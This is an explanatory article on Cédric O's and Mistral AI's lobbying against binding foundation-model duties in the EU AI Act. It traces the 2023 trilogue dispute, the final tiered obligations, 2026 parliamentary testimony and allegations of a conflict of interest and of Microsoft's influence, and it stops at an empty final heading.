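# Cédric O and Mistral AI's lobbying against foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

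## Cédric O, Mistral AI and the rules in dispute

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In 2023, its first year, it lobbied against a plan to impose binding duties on the makers of such models through the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its public affairs adviser, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until May 2022 and held shares in the company. O warned that the Act could kill Mistral, and critics accused him of a conflict of interest. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, and the talks on the law nearly failed. The Act became law in 2024 and included duties for model makers, though for most of them the duties were lighter than the European Parliament had wanted.

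### O and the founding of Mistral

Before he became a minister, O advised the economy minister Pierre Moscovici from 2012 to 2014, then worked for the aerospace group Safran until 2017, according to a biography from the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research institute. He was also a founding member of En Marche, Emmanuel Macron's political movement, and treasurer of its 2017 campaign.

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) is the transcript of a hearing on 13 May 2026 at which O testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, opened with a summary of O's career, which O did not correct. O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior ministerial post, until May 2022. In April 2023 he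 became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo. He was Mistral's public affairs adviser until February 2024.

O moved to Mistral only eleven months after leaving the ministry, so the move was subject to conditions set by the HATVP, the French authority that reviews former ministers' moves into business. His old and new jobs also covered some of the same subjects. O told the committee that he had concluded the Brussels negotiations on the EU's two big platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and that discussion of the AI Act had begun while he was still a minister.

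Accounts differ on whether O is a founder of Mistral. He told the inquiry that he co-founded it, and the PRAIRIE biography describes him as a "non-executive co-founder". But the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders when he testified to the same inquiry a day before O. Mistral AI's website, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, lists the same three men and omits O.

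Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) traces one root of the company to the summer of 2022, when Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, co-founder of the French health insurer Alan, began telling computer scientists and investors that Europe would miss out on AI. He pitched the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page plan for a non-profit with state backing. After he joined up with Mensch and the two engineers from Meta, the group dropped the non-profit idea. Samuelian-Werve and his Alan co-founder Charles Gorintin became advisers and major shareholders, and Fortune puts O alongside them. The three scientists ran the company, while O belonged to a second group that helped set it up, advised it and owned part of it. In the dispute over his lobbying, his shares matter more than what he is called, because he stood to gain if Mistral did well.

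Mensch dates the founding to 28 April 2023 and recalls an initial team of about fifteen, mostly researchers, in France and England. By the end of the year Mistral had about 22 employees. It closed its first funding round on 13 June and released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September. The model was open, meaning that anyone could download it, modify it and run it anywhere. Mensch told the inquiry that this was a way to displace the established players, because he and his colleagues had left their jobs at large American firms convinced that an oligopoly was forming. The open releases also gave Mistral a particular interest in the AI Act, because the drafts differed on whether a company that gives its model away should have the same duties as one that sells access.

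### From the first draft to the December deal

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. The same model can power a translation tool, a customer-service bot and a program that ranks job applicants. Such models fit poorly into the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, of 21 April 2021, which regulated AI according to its use. The draft banned a few practices and put heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It left most other software alone and had no rules for a model that its maker had not designed for a specific purpose.

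EU laws of this kind need the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Each first settles its own position. The governments began to fill the gap in 2022. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) recounts that a draft under the French presidency of the Council, in the first half of that year, applied some obligations to general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems, and that the Czech presidency that followed proposed the full set. O was France's digital minister for most of the French presidency. The hearing transcript does not show what part, if any, he had in that draft.

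The position the Council finally adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, was softer than this history suggests. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but not directly. The European Commission's *Council of EU*, a summary of the text, explains that a later implementing act would specify how they applied. A provider could also avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

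Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, the day after Mistral's first funding round. Comparing the two texts, the Council of the EU noted that Parliament's new Article 28b targeted foundation models before anyone built them into a product, and put the requirements in the law itself instead of leaving them to the Commission. The duties applied whatever the risk category of the eventual use. Makers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data for bias, test for performance and security, document the model and register it in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Article 28b expressly covered models under free and open-source licences, so it would have applied to Mistral despite the company's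 plan to give its models away.

Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a common text in the closed meetings known as the trilogue. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, represented the governments. On 24 October the negotiators converged on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe this as initial progress. On its face, the approach was already a concession to smaller developers.

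In 2026 O told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the original Act had been well balanced, that the Commission "woke up" after Elon Musk's letter on AI risk and rushed to regulate large models, and that the provisions he objected to appeared in September 2023. He is partly right about the date, since the idea of singling out models by their power does come from that autumn. But he objected that the EU had begun to regulate a technology instead of its uses, and Parliament had already voted to do that in June, in a stricter form.

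The October agreement lasted about two weeks. On Friday 10 November, at a technical meeting of the trilogue, Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session early after learning that some governments wanted the whole approach to foundation models withdrawn. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* says France and Germany led the push, arguing that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) adds Italy, which had joined them by the following week at the latest. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that as he left the room he would have put the law's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%".

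The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper, calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to sign up to a code and publish a model card, a short document describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the code. The law itself would regulate applications. Fortune (2023) summarized the proposal as self-regulation for providers like OpenAI and stricter rules for those who deploy AI in high-risk settings.

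It did not persuade the other side. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended with no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure", in a letter quoted in Bareis's Verfassungsblog article.

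The last trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators had provisional terms for foundation models by early the next morning, but police use of AI was harder to settle and kept the talks going until 8 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, drawing on a document seen by Reuters, reports that the Commission would keep a list of models posing a "systemic risk" and that all providers would have to publish detailed summaries of their training content. These terms returned to October's tiered approach, with binding obligations.

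### The duties in the final Act

The final law drops the term "foundation model" and speaks of general-purpose AI models.

| Text | What the model maker owes | Force and exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | For every foundation model: risk reduction, data checks, performance and security testing, documentation, registration | Binding, open models included |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | A code of conduct and a model card | No sanctions at first |
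| Final Act, at or below 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Binding; open models exempt from the first two |
| Final Act, above 10^25 operations | All of these, plus model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Binding, open models included |

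The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, sets out the four basic duties. The technical documentation is for the authorities, who can ask for it. The second set of documents goes to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and must enable them to understand the model's limits and meet their own obligations. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. An exempt developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary.

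The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the line between the tiers. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has "high-impact capabilities" and so carries systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as carrying systemic risk, and it can move the line as the technology changes.

In 2023, Mistral was far below this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Mistral 7B has roughly 7 billion parameters, so it would have needed some 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, over a hundred times what Meta used that year for its Llama 2 models. As an open model below the threshold, it would have fallen under the lightest rules in the final Act.

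artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties for developers above the threshold. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. A developer who passes the threshold has to notify the Commission and carry out these duties, but does not need a licence before release. O therefore overstated the requirement when he told the inquiry that such a developer has to request an authorisation.

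The AI Act kept the idea of codes from the three governments' paper, but gave them a smaller role. Providers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they follow a code. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, they may follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't must satisfy the Commission by other means.

All of these model duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and remain in force as of December 2026. Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act* set that starting date and delayed only the article on fines for model providers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed other dates in July 2026 but not that one. It also kept the grace period for older models, which gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market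 before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

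The 2026 amendments did postpone the rules on high-risk uses, the part of the law that the three governments had wanted to rely on. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For now, the EU regulates the models but has yet to apply most of its rules on high-risk uses, roughly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023. O, who now runs a company that sells AI-based educational products to parents, told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, above all where children are concerned.

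## The case Mistral made, and how it has held up

On 16 November 2023, six days after Parliament's negotiators cut short their meeting, Arthur Mensch published a statement on the AI Act. He compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he argued, but governments ban the malware and strengthen the networks it attacks rather than regulate C. He said that language models were just a more abstract way to program a computer and that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement's central paragraph on his blog.

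On this view, a model does no harm until someone uses it, so the law should bind whoever builds or runs the application. Mensch kept to this position after the Act was settled, arguing in a 2024 TIME profile, *Mistral AI*, that lawmakers should regulate how others use general-purpose models, not the models themselves. O made the same case under oath in May 2026, comparing models to hammers, which no rules govern even though hitting someone with one is forbidden. He credited the comparison to the French engineer Luc Julia.

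### The model as a neutral tool

Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where you strike. She was referring to the algorithms that choose what people see on social platforms, but her point also applies to language models. A programmer can read the code that specifies what a C program does, but a model's answer depends on its training data and how its maker tuned it, and a customer usually cannot inspect either.

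Suppose a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of someone else's model. If tests on sample CVs show that the tool marks women down, the company can try to correct the output, but it may be unable to find out whether the training data is the cause. A law that regulated only applications would make this company responsible for the result while leaving it to rely on the model maker's goodwill for information. Some of the cost of compliance would move from a few model makers to their many customers, some of which are also small European firms.

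Mistral had a partial answer, because anyone could download its models and test them. But a model's weights do not show what was in its training data. After Mistral released a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticized its thin documentation in a Politico newsletter, *France's Mistral takes victory lap* (2023). He thought the model would probably not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption.

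Mistral's leaders have also undercut the comparison. In a Medium post that December, quoted in the same newsletter, O warned that if every provider were American, people would come to see the world through "American-inspired" tools. He wrote that a Frenchman asked who invented the airplane might name Clément Ader, while GPT-4 would name the Wright brothers. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2026 that AI shapes culture, language and ethics, and that Mistral's models "have a certain politics". This is a good argument for having European models, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model is as neutral as C or a hammer.

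Mensch's statement also called foundation models the "engine" behind applications and said that no one can regulate an engine without a use. But the EU requires manufacturers of engines for tractors and construction machinery to get them approved against emission limits before selling them, whatever the machine will later do. Being a component is therefore no reason for exemption, though this does not prove that language models need similar rules.

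O's narrower complaint, about using computing power as a yardstick, is stronger. He told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that it made no sense to apply the same rule whether a powerful model helped the weather service Météo-France study clouds, helped a laboratory develop drugs or suggested cat videos. The weather example does not work, because the Act's model duties cover only general-purpose models, those able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only forecasts weather falls outside them however much computation it took to train. But training computation is a crude measure of danger, since a developer can improve a model without using more computation to train it.

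O said he would accept strong obligations for companies in risky fields or with very many users, as in the EU's rules for large platforms. The Act already lets the Commission consider user numbers when it designates a model as a systemic risk. User numbers would not work well as the only test, though, because that test could miss a model with few users that could help one of them carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.

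### The cost to small companies

The economic half of the case first appeared in an open letter from about 150 European companies in the summer of 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, names three initiators of the letter: O, Airbus chairman René Obermann, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia, which had just invested in Mistral. At least two of the three therefore had a stake in the company's success.

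Mensch, Lample and Lacroix signed the letter, whose signatories claimed that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They objected that Parliament's version would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use and burden their developers with disproportionate costs and liability. They also warned that innovative companies and investors might leave Europe, according to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023). The signatories accepted a duty of care in developing AI and labelling its output, but did not want the details written into law. They proposed an expert regulatory body that could adapt quickly and work with the United States.

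O's starkest warning came that autumn, when Euractiv reported him as saying that the Act could kill Mistral. This is Euractiv's paraphrase, so it is unclear which draft he meant or how literally he meant it. According to IAPP, home-grown start-ups such as Mistral feared that the Act would "kill" AI start-ups based in the EU. Taylor Wessing names Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha as leading critics of the model rules.

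These warnings are based on the fixed costs of compliance. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testing and paperwork over billions in revenue, while a start-up has to pay for them out of its research budget. Mensch still makes this argument. "Regulation favours the big players," he said in 2026, as translated in Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. He added at the hearing that new rules also reward lobbying, and that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

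The objection that fixed costs hurt small companies most was serious against Parliament's June draft, which put the same duties on every maker. It became much weaker in October, when the negotiators turned to a tiered approach that lightened the duties on small companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and the Politico newsletter agree that the threshold the negotiators finally chose covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. The burden on small companies is no reason to spare OpenAI, as the proposal from France, Germany and Italy would have done.

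Mistral could reply that it did not intend to stay small. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size reaches the threshold at about 13.6 trillion tokens, and Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion that spring. Mistral did not say how many tokens it used, but within a year of the deal it was building models large enough for the upper tier to matter. So it had a commercial reason to oppose duties that did not yet apply to it.

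Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the EU's internal market, publicly answered Mistral in late November 2023, while speaking to start-ups and investors at an event held by the newspaper La Tribune in Marseille. According to HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), he said that it was normal for Mistral to lobby, but that the company was defending its business and not the public interest. By contrast, he praised Kyutai, a new Paris laboratory funded by Xavier Niel, the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, for serving the common good.

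The public affairs manager of another French technology company, who was in the room, found this unfair. Speaking anonymously, the manager said that Mistral did serve private interests, but that the public could use its models as freely as Kyutai's. Breton's remark is relevant to how far governments should have trusted the claim that Mistral's survival was at stake, because outsiders had little evidence for it beyond the company's word. The remark does not rebut the fixed-cost argument, which could be right even though Mistral stood to gain from it.

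### Mistral under the final Act

Within days of the December 2023 deal, Mistral announced a $415 million funding round that valued it at $2 billion. In early 2024 Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. He still had objections, and said the law should not force him to disclose business secrets. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, called the final version "fine" and credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

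Mistral kept asking for looser rules while preparing to follow the existing ones. In March 2025, MLex reported that Mensch considered the Act premature and too focused on technology, but did not see regulation as Europe's biggest problem. In July 2025, he joined the heads of more than forty European companies in calling for a two-year pause, which would have covered the duties for AI models due to start that August. Later that month, Mistral agreed to sign the Commission's Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign.

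The most concrete evidence on costs is Mensch's sworn testimony of 12 May 2026 that Mistral had a compliance team of five. He said this was "doable" for a company of Mistral's size, though tiresome. The five did not work only on the AI Act, since Mensch was describing compliance with a set of overlapping laws that included the EU's data protection regulation and its copyright rules. Mistral then had about 1,000 employees, so the team made up about 0.5% of its staff. The Commission could not fine model makers until August, however, and the work may have grown since then.

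Mensch put the lack of a single market first in his list of what holds European companies back. To hire in a new country, Mistral has to set up a legal entity there and learn another set of rules on tax, stock options and employment. He had signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts to operate in about ten countries. O testified the next day that the first problem for European technology companies was money.

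Mistral has grown quickly. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in 2025, according to RTÉ, and Mensch put the figure at €12 billion at the hearing. He was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

### Whether the stricter draft would have killed it

None of this directly refutes O's warning, because the law he warned about never took effect. Parliament's draft would have applied in full to Mistral's first model, even though it was small and free, while the final Act imposes far fewer duties on such a model. The Act's rules for models also did not apply until August 2025, when Mistral was already worth billions. The final rules may be "perfectly manageable", as Mensch put it, only because the lobbying worked.

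Still, the stricter draft may not have been fatal. Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023, and even at €200,000 each, five compliance staff would have cost about 1 percent of that per year, though they would have made up almost a quarter of its workforce at the end of 2023. The company would also have had time to prepare, since the Commission's original proposal allowed two years between the law's entry into force and its application.

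Investors also backed Mistral despite the prospect of strict rules. Parliament's committees approved the foundation-model duties on 11 May 2023, a month before Mistral closed its first round, so anyone who invested in June could have read the strict text. They may, however, have expected governments to soften it.

The warning would be stronger if it were based on uncertainty rather than headcount. A duty to reduce foreseeable risks to democracy has no obvious end point, and a developer who has released a model openly cannot recall it if a regulator later finds those efforts inadequate. A cautious founder might have kept the model closed or started the company elsewhere. The draft would probably have slowed Mistral and might have changed its open-release strategy, but the claim that it would have killed the company is unproven and looks exaggerated.

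At the hearing, Chatelain said she was delighted that the Act had not prevented Mistral from doing very well. O replied that Mistral was older than the Act, and that a very good question would be whether anyone could have created it afterwards. Mensch had made a similar point the day before, saying that Mistral could afford five compliance staff but that someone starting out now would be scared and want to leave for the United States. He said France was already losing many entrepreneurs this way, but gave no figures.

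The question is fair, because we can't learn about companies that never started by looking only at one that survived. Chatelain replied that new AI start-ups appear in France every day, but that doesn't settle the question either, since most of them build on other companies' models and do not train their own. Earlier in the hearing, O had given a more relevant example, Yann LeCun, the French AI pioneer who used to lead AI research at Meta. LeCun had recently founded a company and raised about €1 billion within weeks on the strength of an idea, with the model duties already in force. But he is one of the most famous researchers in the field, and an unknown team could fare very differently.

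Better evidence may not exist yet. Chatelain said the committee had been looking for economic studies of what European regulation costs companies, particularly the data protection law, which has applied since 2018. No witness had been able to provide one, according to Chatelain, and O had none to offer either.

### O's account of his own position

Chatelain suggested to O that his position had shifted between his time in government and at Mistral. He replied that his views had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations to prove it.

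Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in 2022 O, then still a minister, told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation" of AI, and that he would accept having a different framework in Europe from the one in the United States. The group calls this completely different from his later views. That goes too far, because the Commission's draft at the time regulated uses of AI, which O still favours, and it is consistent to want strict rules for uses and none for models. He told the inquiry that some of the rules on high-risk AI should be tougher, including those for his own new company's products for children.

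His claim that the disputed provisions date from September 2023 is less convincing. That date roughly fits the tiers based on computing power, but the open letter he helped start had attacked Parliament's rules for foundation models at least two months earlier on the same ground, that they applied regardless of use.

The "authorisation" O complained about is only a notification, due within two weeks, in which the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. When Chatelain asked which articles caused the trouble, O said he could not remember exactly.

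His position does seem to have changed on one point. In 2022 he was willing to let Europe go its own way on AI regulation. On 19 May 2023, three weeks after Mistral's founding, *Bridging the AI Regulation Gap* (O, 2023) called on American and European policymakers to establish a common framework for the "significant risks posed by generative AI". The companies' letter also asked for cooperation with the United States. ChatGPT had appeared in between and gave many people reason to reconsider AI. But O had also acquired shares in a company that would have to compete with American ones, so a gap between European and American rules had become a cost to him personally.

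## Mistral's access to governments and its effect on the law

Most of the public evidence about Mistral's contacts with officials in 2023 comes from three groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics: Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, the Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany. They published their findings in a joint press release on 12 March 2024, the day before Parliament's final vote on the AI Act (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). They wanted to stop companies from weakening the rules further when the EU applied them. Their conclusions therefore call for some caution, but much of their evidence consists of meeting records and official documents that others can check.

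### Mistral's contacts in 2023

Mistral's first known meeting with the Commission was with Roberto Viola, the civil servant in charge of its digital department, which had drafted the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory places the meeting just over two months after the company's creation, so around the start of July 2023, and gives the subject as generative AI. It does not name Mistral's representatives. Such access was unusual for a company with so few staff, but Mistral was one of many visitors. Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report *Byte by byte* found that the Commission's meetings on AI peaked that June and July, right after Parliament settled its position. Google reported ten AI meetings with commissioners and their staff in 2023.

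Corporate Europe Observatory reports that President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace, but it gives neither a date nor a guest list. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

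The group takes this as a sign that the dinner shaped France's position on the AI Act. But the remark it quotes does not mention the Act, and the announcement could just as well have concerned funding or computing power. Polu was also speaking for himself, not for Mistral. His remark is good evidence that founders of small AI companies could get quick results from the president, but weak evidence about this law.

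In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a committee to advise the government on generative AI. O and Mensch, who both owned shares in Mistral, had seats alongside representatives of Google, Meta, Renault and the software company Dassault Systèmes. The committee gave them an official channel to the government in the months before France came out against binding rules for models. Corporate Europe Observatory does not say what advice, if any, the committee gave on the AI Act.

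Mistral also opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put O in charge of EU relations, according to an article in Social Europe. The article shares passages with Corporate Europe Observatory's report, so it is probably not an independent source.

### The campaign groups' figures

For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory used a database of 51,846 lobby meetings reported by members of the European Parliament. The researchers selected meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI and sorted the visitors by type. Of 277 such meetings in 2023, up to mid-October, 185 were with companies or trade associations. The industry share was higher among senior Commission officials, with 84 of 97 meetings, while twelve were with civil society and one was with academics.

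The group also used freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government to obtain papers that large technology companies had sent to member states. It interviewed the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak and several people who did not want to be named.

The 2024 report puts industry's share of senior Commission meetings on AI in 2023 at 78 percent. The joint press release misstates this as 78 percent of senior officials having met industry. Under either description, the figure measures access rather than persuasion. It also treats industry as one bloc, although Google, Microsoft and Mistral wanted different things. It provides little information about Mistral, whose best connections were in Paris.

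The evidence on Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German counterpart, is more specific. Between June and November 2023 the company had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries (the senior officials just below ministers), including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the cabinet invited Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, to a retreat at Meseberg, where he met the entire government. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) shows that the company first entered the German lobby register on 17 August.

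Corporate Europe Observatory gives no similar count for Mistral and French ministers, so the 12 meetings can't show which company had better access. LobbyControl also obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the EU should regulate applications of AI, not the models, as the German government later argued too. The French case drew more attention but is harder to judge, because the group cites no such papers from Mistral to the French government.

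### The Microsoft partnership

On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the AI Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train its models and distribute them on Microsoft's servers. The investment was under 1 percent of Mistral's $2 billion valuation. But Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the American giants, and its new flagship model, Mistral Large, would not be open. Mistral did not respond that day to questions from Fortune (2024).

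Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had followed the negotiations closely, asked whether the companies had already been working on the deal while Mistral was playing the "European champion" in Brussels and Paris. If so, he wrote in a comment reposted on the Nexa mailing list, the affair might be "a masterclass in astroturfing", or corporate lobbying disguised as an independent cause. He added that many people involved in the Act had noticed the large companies' lobbying on general-purpose models subside towards the end of the negotiations. He thought they could stay out because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

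Green members of the European Parliament then asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency. Separately, the Commission said it would look at the two companies' partnership under competition law.

In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that the talks had coincided with Mistral's campaign. The extent of the overlap depends on how long "some months" was. Three months would put the start of the talks in late November 2023, at the height of the dispute. Two months would put it after the December deal on the Act, but before national governments approved the final text on 2 February 2024.

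The competition inquiries did not settle who was behind Mistral's lobbying. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in May 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not qualify for a merger investigation. That decision concerned the company's influence over Mistral as a business, not Mistral's lobbying. It is unclear what came of the Commission's review or the Green members' request.

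Microsoft's own lobbying papers count somewhat against the idea that Mistral was a front for Microsoft. In an "updated position" dated 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate "only the most capable category of models". A month later, Mensch instead attacked the two-tier system itself on social media, saying that it would discourage innovative newcomers.

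Microsoft stood to gain if Mistral succeeded, because Microsoft's partner OpenAI would also have escaped binding duties. That gave Microsoft a reason to keep quiet, whether or not the companies had agreed on anything. Officials weighing Mistral's appeal to European sovereignty would have wanted to know about the talks, so the timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not show that Microsoft directed the campaign.

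According to the French Tech Journal, Microsoft has since committed billions of dollars to use part of Mistral's expanded computing capacity in Europe, which makes it a major customer as well as an investor.

### Whether Mistral and Aleph Alpha tipped the scales

Corporate Europe Observatory claims that the two start-ups' lobbying "tipped the scales" against stricter rules. Politicians made similar accusations. In the French Senate, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported, though her accusation does not show that they succeeded.

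The timing supports the claim that Mistral influenced France's position. France's 2022 draft, written before Mistral existed, put some obligations on general-purpose AI, but by November 2023 France was leading the opposition to binding rules. In between, Mistral's people had met the president and joined the government's committee. O had written that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European large language models from emerging. The three governments' paper then adopted the companies' position that only applications should be regulated.

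The companies also thought the late changes had helped them. Four days after the December deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it and said recent changes were likely to prevent overregulation in some areas.

The argument for regulating only the uses of AI, and not the technology itself, was older than Mistral. According to *Byte by byte*, OpenAI presented this argument to the EU shortly before releasing ChatGPT. Minutes of a Commission meeting in March 2023, a month before Mistral's founding, show Microsoft asking for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". A French or German official could have heard the argument from several companies, or taken it from the Commission's original draft.

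France also had its own reasons to protect AI companies. According to a review of the national AI strategy published by ActuIA (2024), the country had only one company building generative foundation models at the start of 2023, LightOn, and the priority for the first half of that year was to move money from the existing strategy into generative AI. The review is a flattering account by people who favoured the policy, but it fits the politics of the time. A government that had just decided to fund a French AI industry would be wary of rules that might hold it back, even without lobbying from Mistral.

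Germany's motives went beyond Aleph Alpha too. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings, an internal memo at Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the wide media coverage. In mid-November the main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation of foundation models, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Both represent far larger employers than Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Their letter came a week after the talks broke down, so it cannot explain how the revolt began, but it shows the position had wide support in industry.

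The campaign groups' explanation is weakest for Italy. Italian officials met their French and German colleagues and technology companies at a summit in October 2023, but the groups' evidence on Mistral and Aleph Alpha concerns the French and German governments and does not explain why Italy joined them.

American companies were also lobbying hard. Google told member states in October that negotiators should reject a special tier for advanced models. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. The US government circulated suggested edits to the Act in August. Mensch said of the American companies in Brussels, at the Assemblée nationale in 2026, that "they are the ones who win". He was speaking of regulation in general, though, and had an interest in playing down his influence.

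The claim also depends on how much the revolt of November 2023 changed. The three governments did not get their main demand, since the final duties are binding. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, told a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December that the compromise was probably based on a Spanish proposal of 28 November. The tiered approach dated from October, before the revolt.

A better measure of its effect is the difference between the October plans and the December deal. In October, negotiators were considering regular outside vetting and independent audits for "very capable" models. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers made such models. The final threshold initially covered only GPT-4, and developers may do the required evaluations themselves.

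The upper tier did become significantly narrower and softer. But Microsoft had asked governments to remove references to independent experts, and the American edits included weaker requirements for those experts' independence. American companies gained most at first because Mistral was still far below the threshold. The exemption for open models fits Mistral's interests better, though it also suited Meta, which released its models openly too.

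On this evidence, Mistral probably helped to harden France's position, which nearly stopped the law from passing. No one has proved that the company decided the outcome, and its existence may have mattered more than its lobbying. A government that wants a national champion can defend one without being asked, and France could point to Mistral as soon as the company had money and good researchers.

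Internal documents could show whether Mistral influenced the French government or the two already agreed. If French negotiating instructions from the spring of 2023 already opposed rules for models, Mistral was lobbying a government that shared its view. If the instructions changed after the dinner or a committee meeting, and especially if they adopted the company's wording, the case for influence would be strong. It would also help to know whether France ever went against its own earlier preferences to side with Mistral, or favored the company over other French interests, such as publishers who wanted to know which models had been trained on their work.

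Sworn testimony could fill some of the gaps, but no one at the 2026 parliamentary inquiry asked O or Mensch whom they had met in 2023.

### Access since the Act

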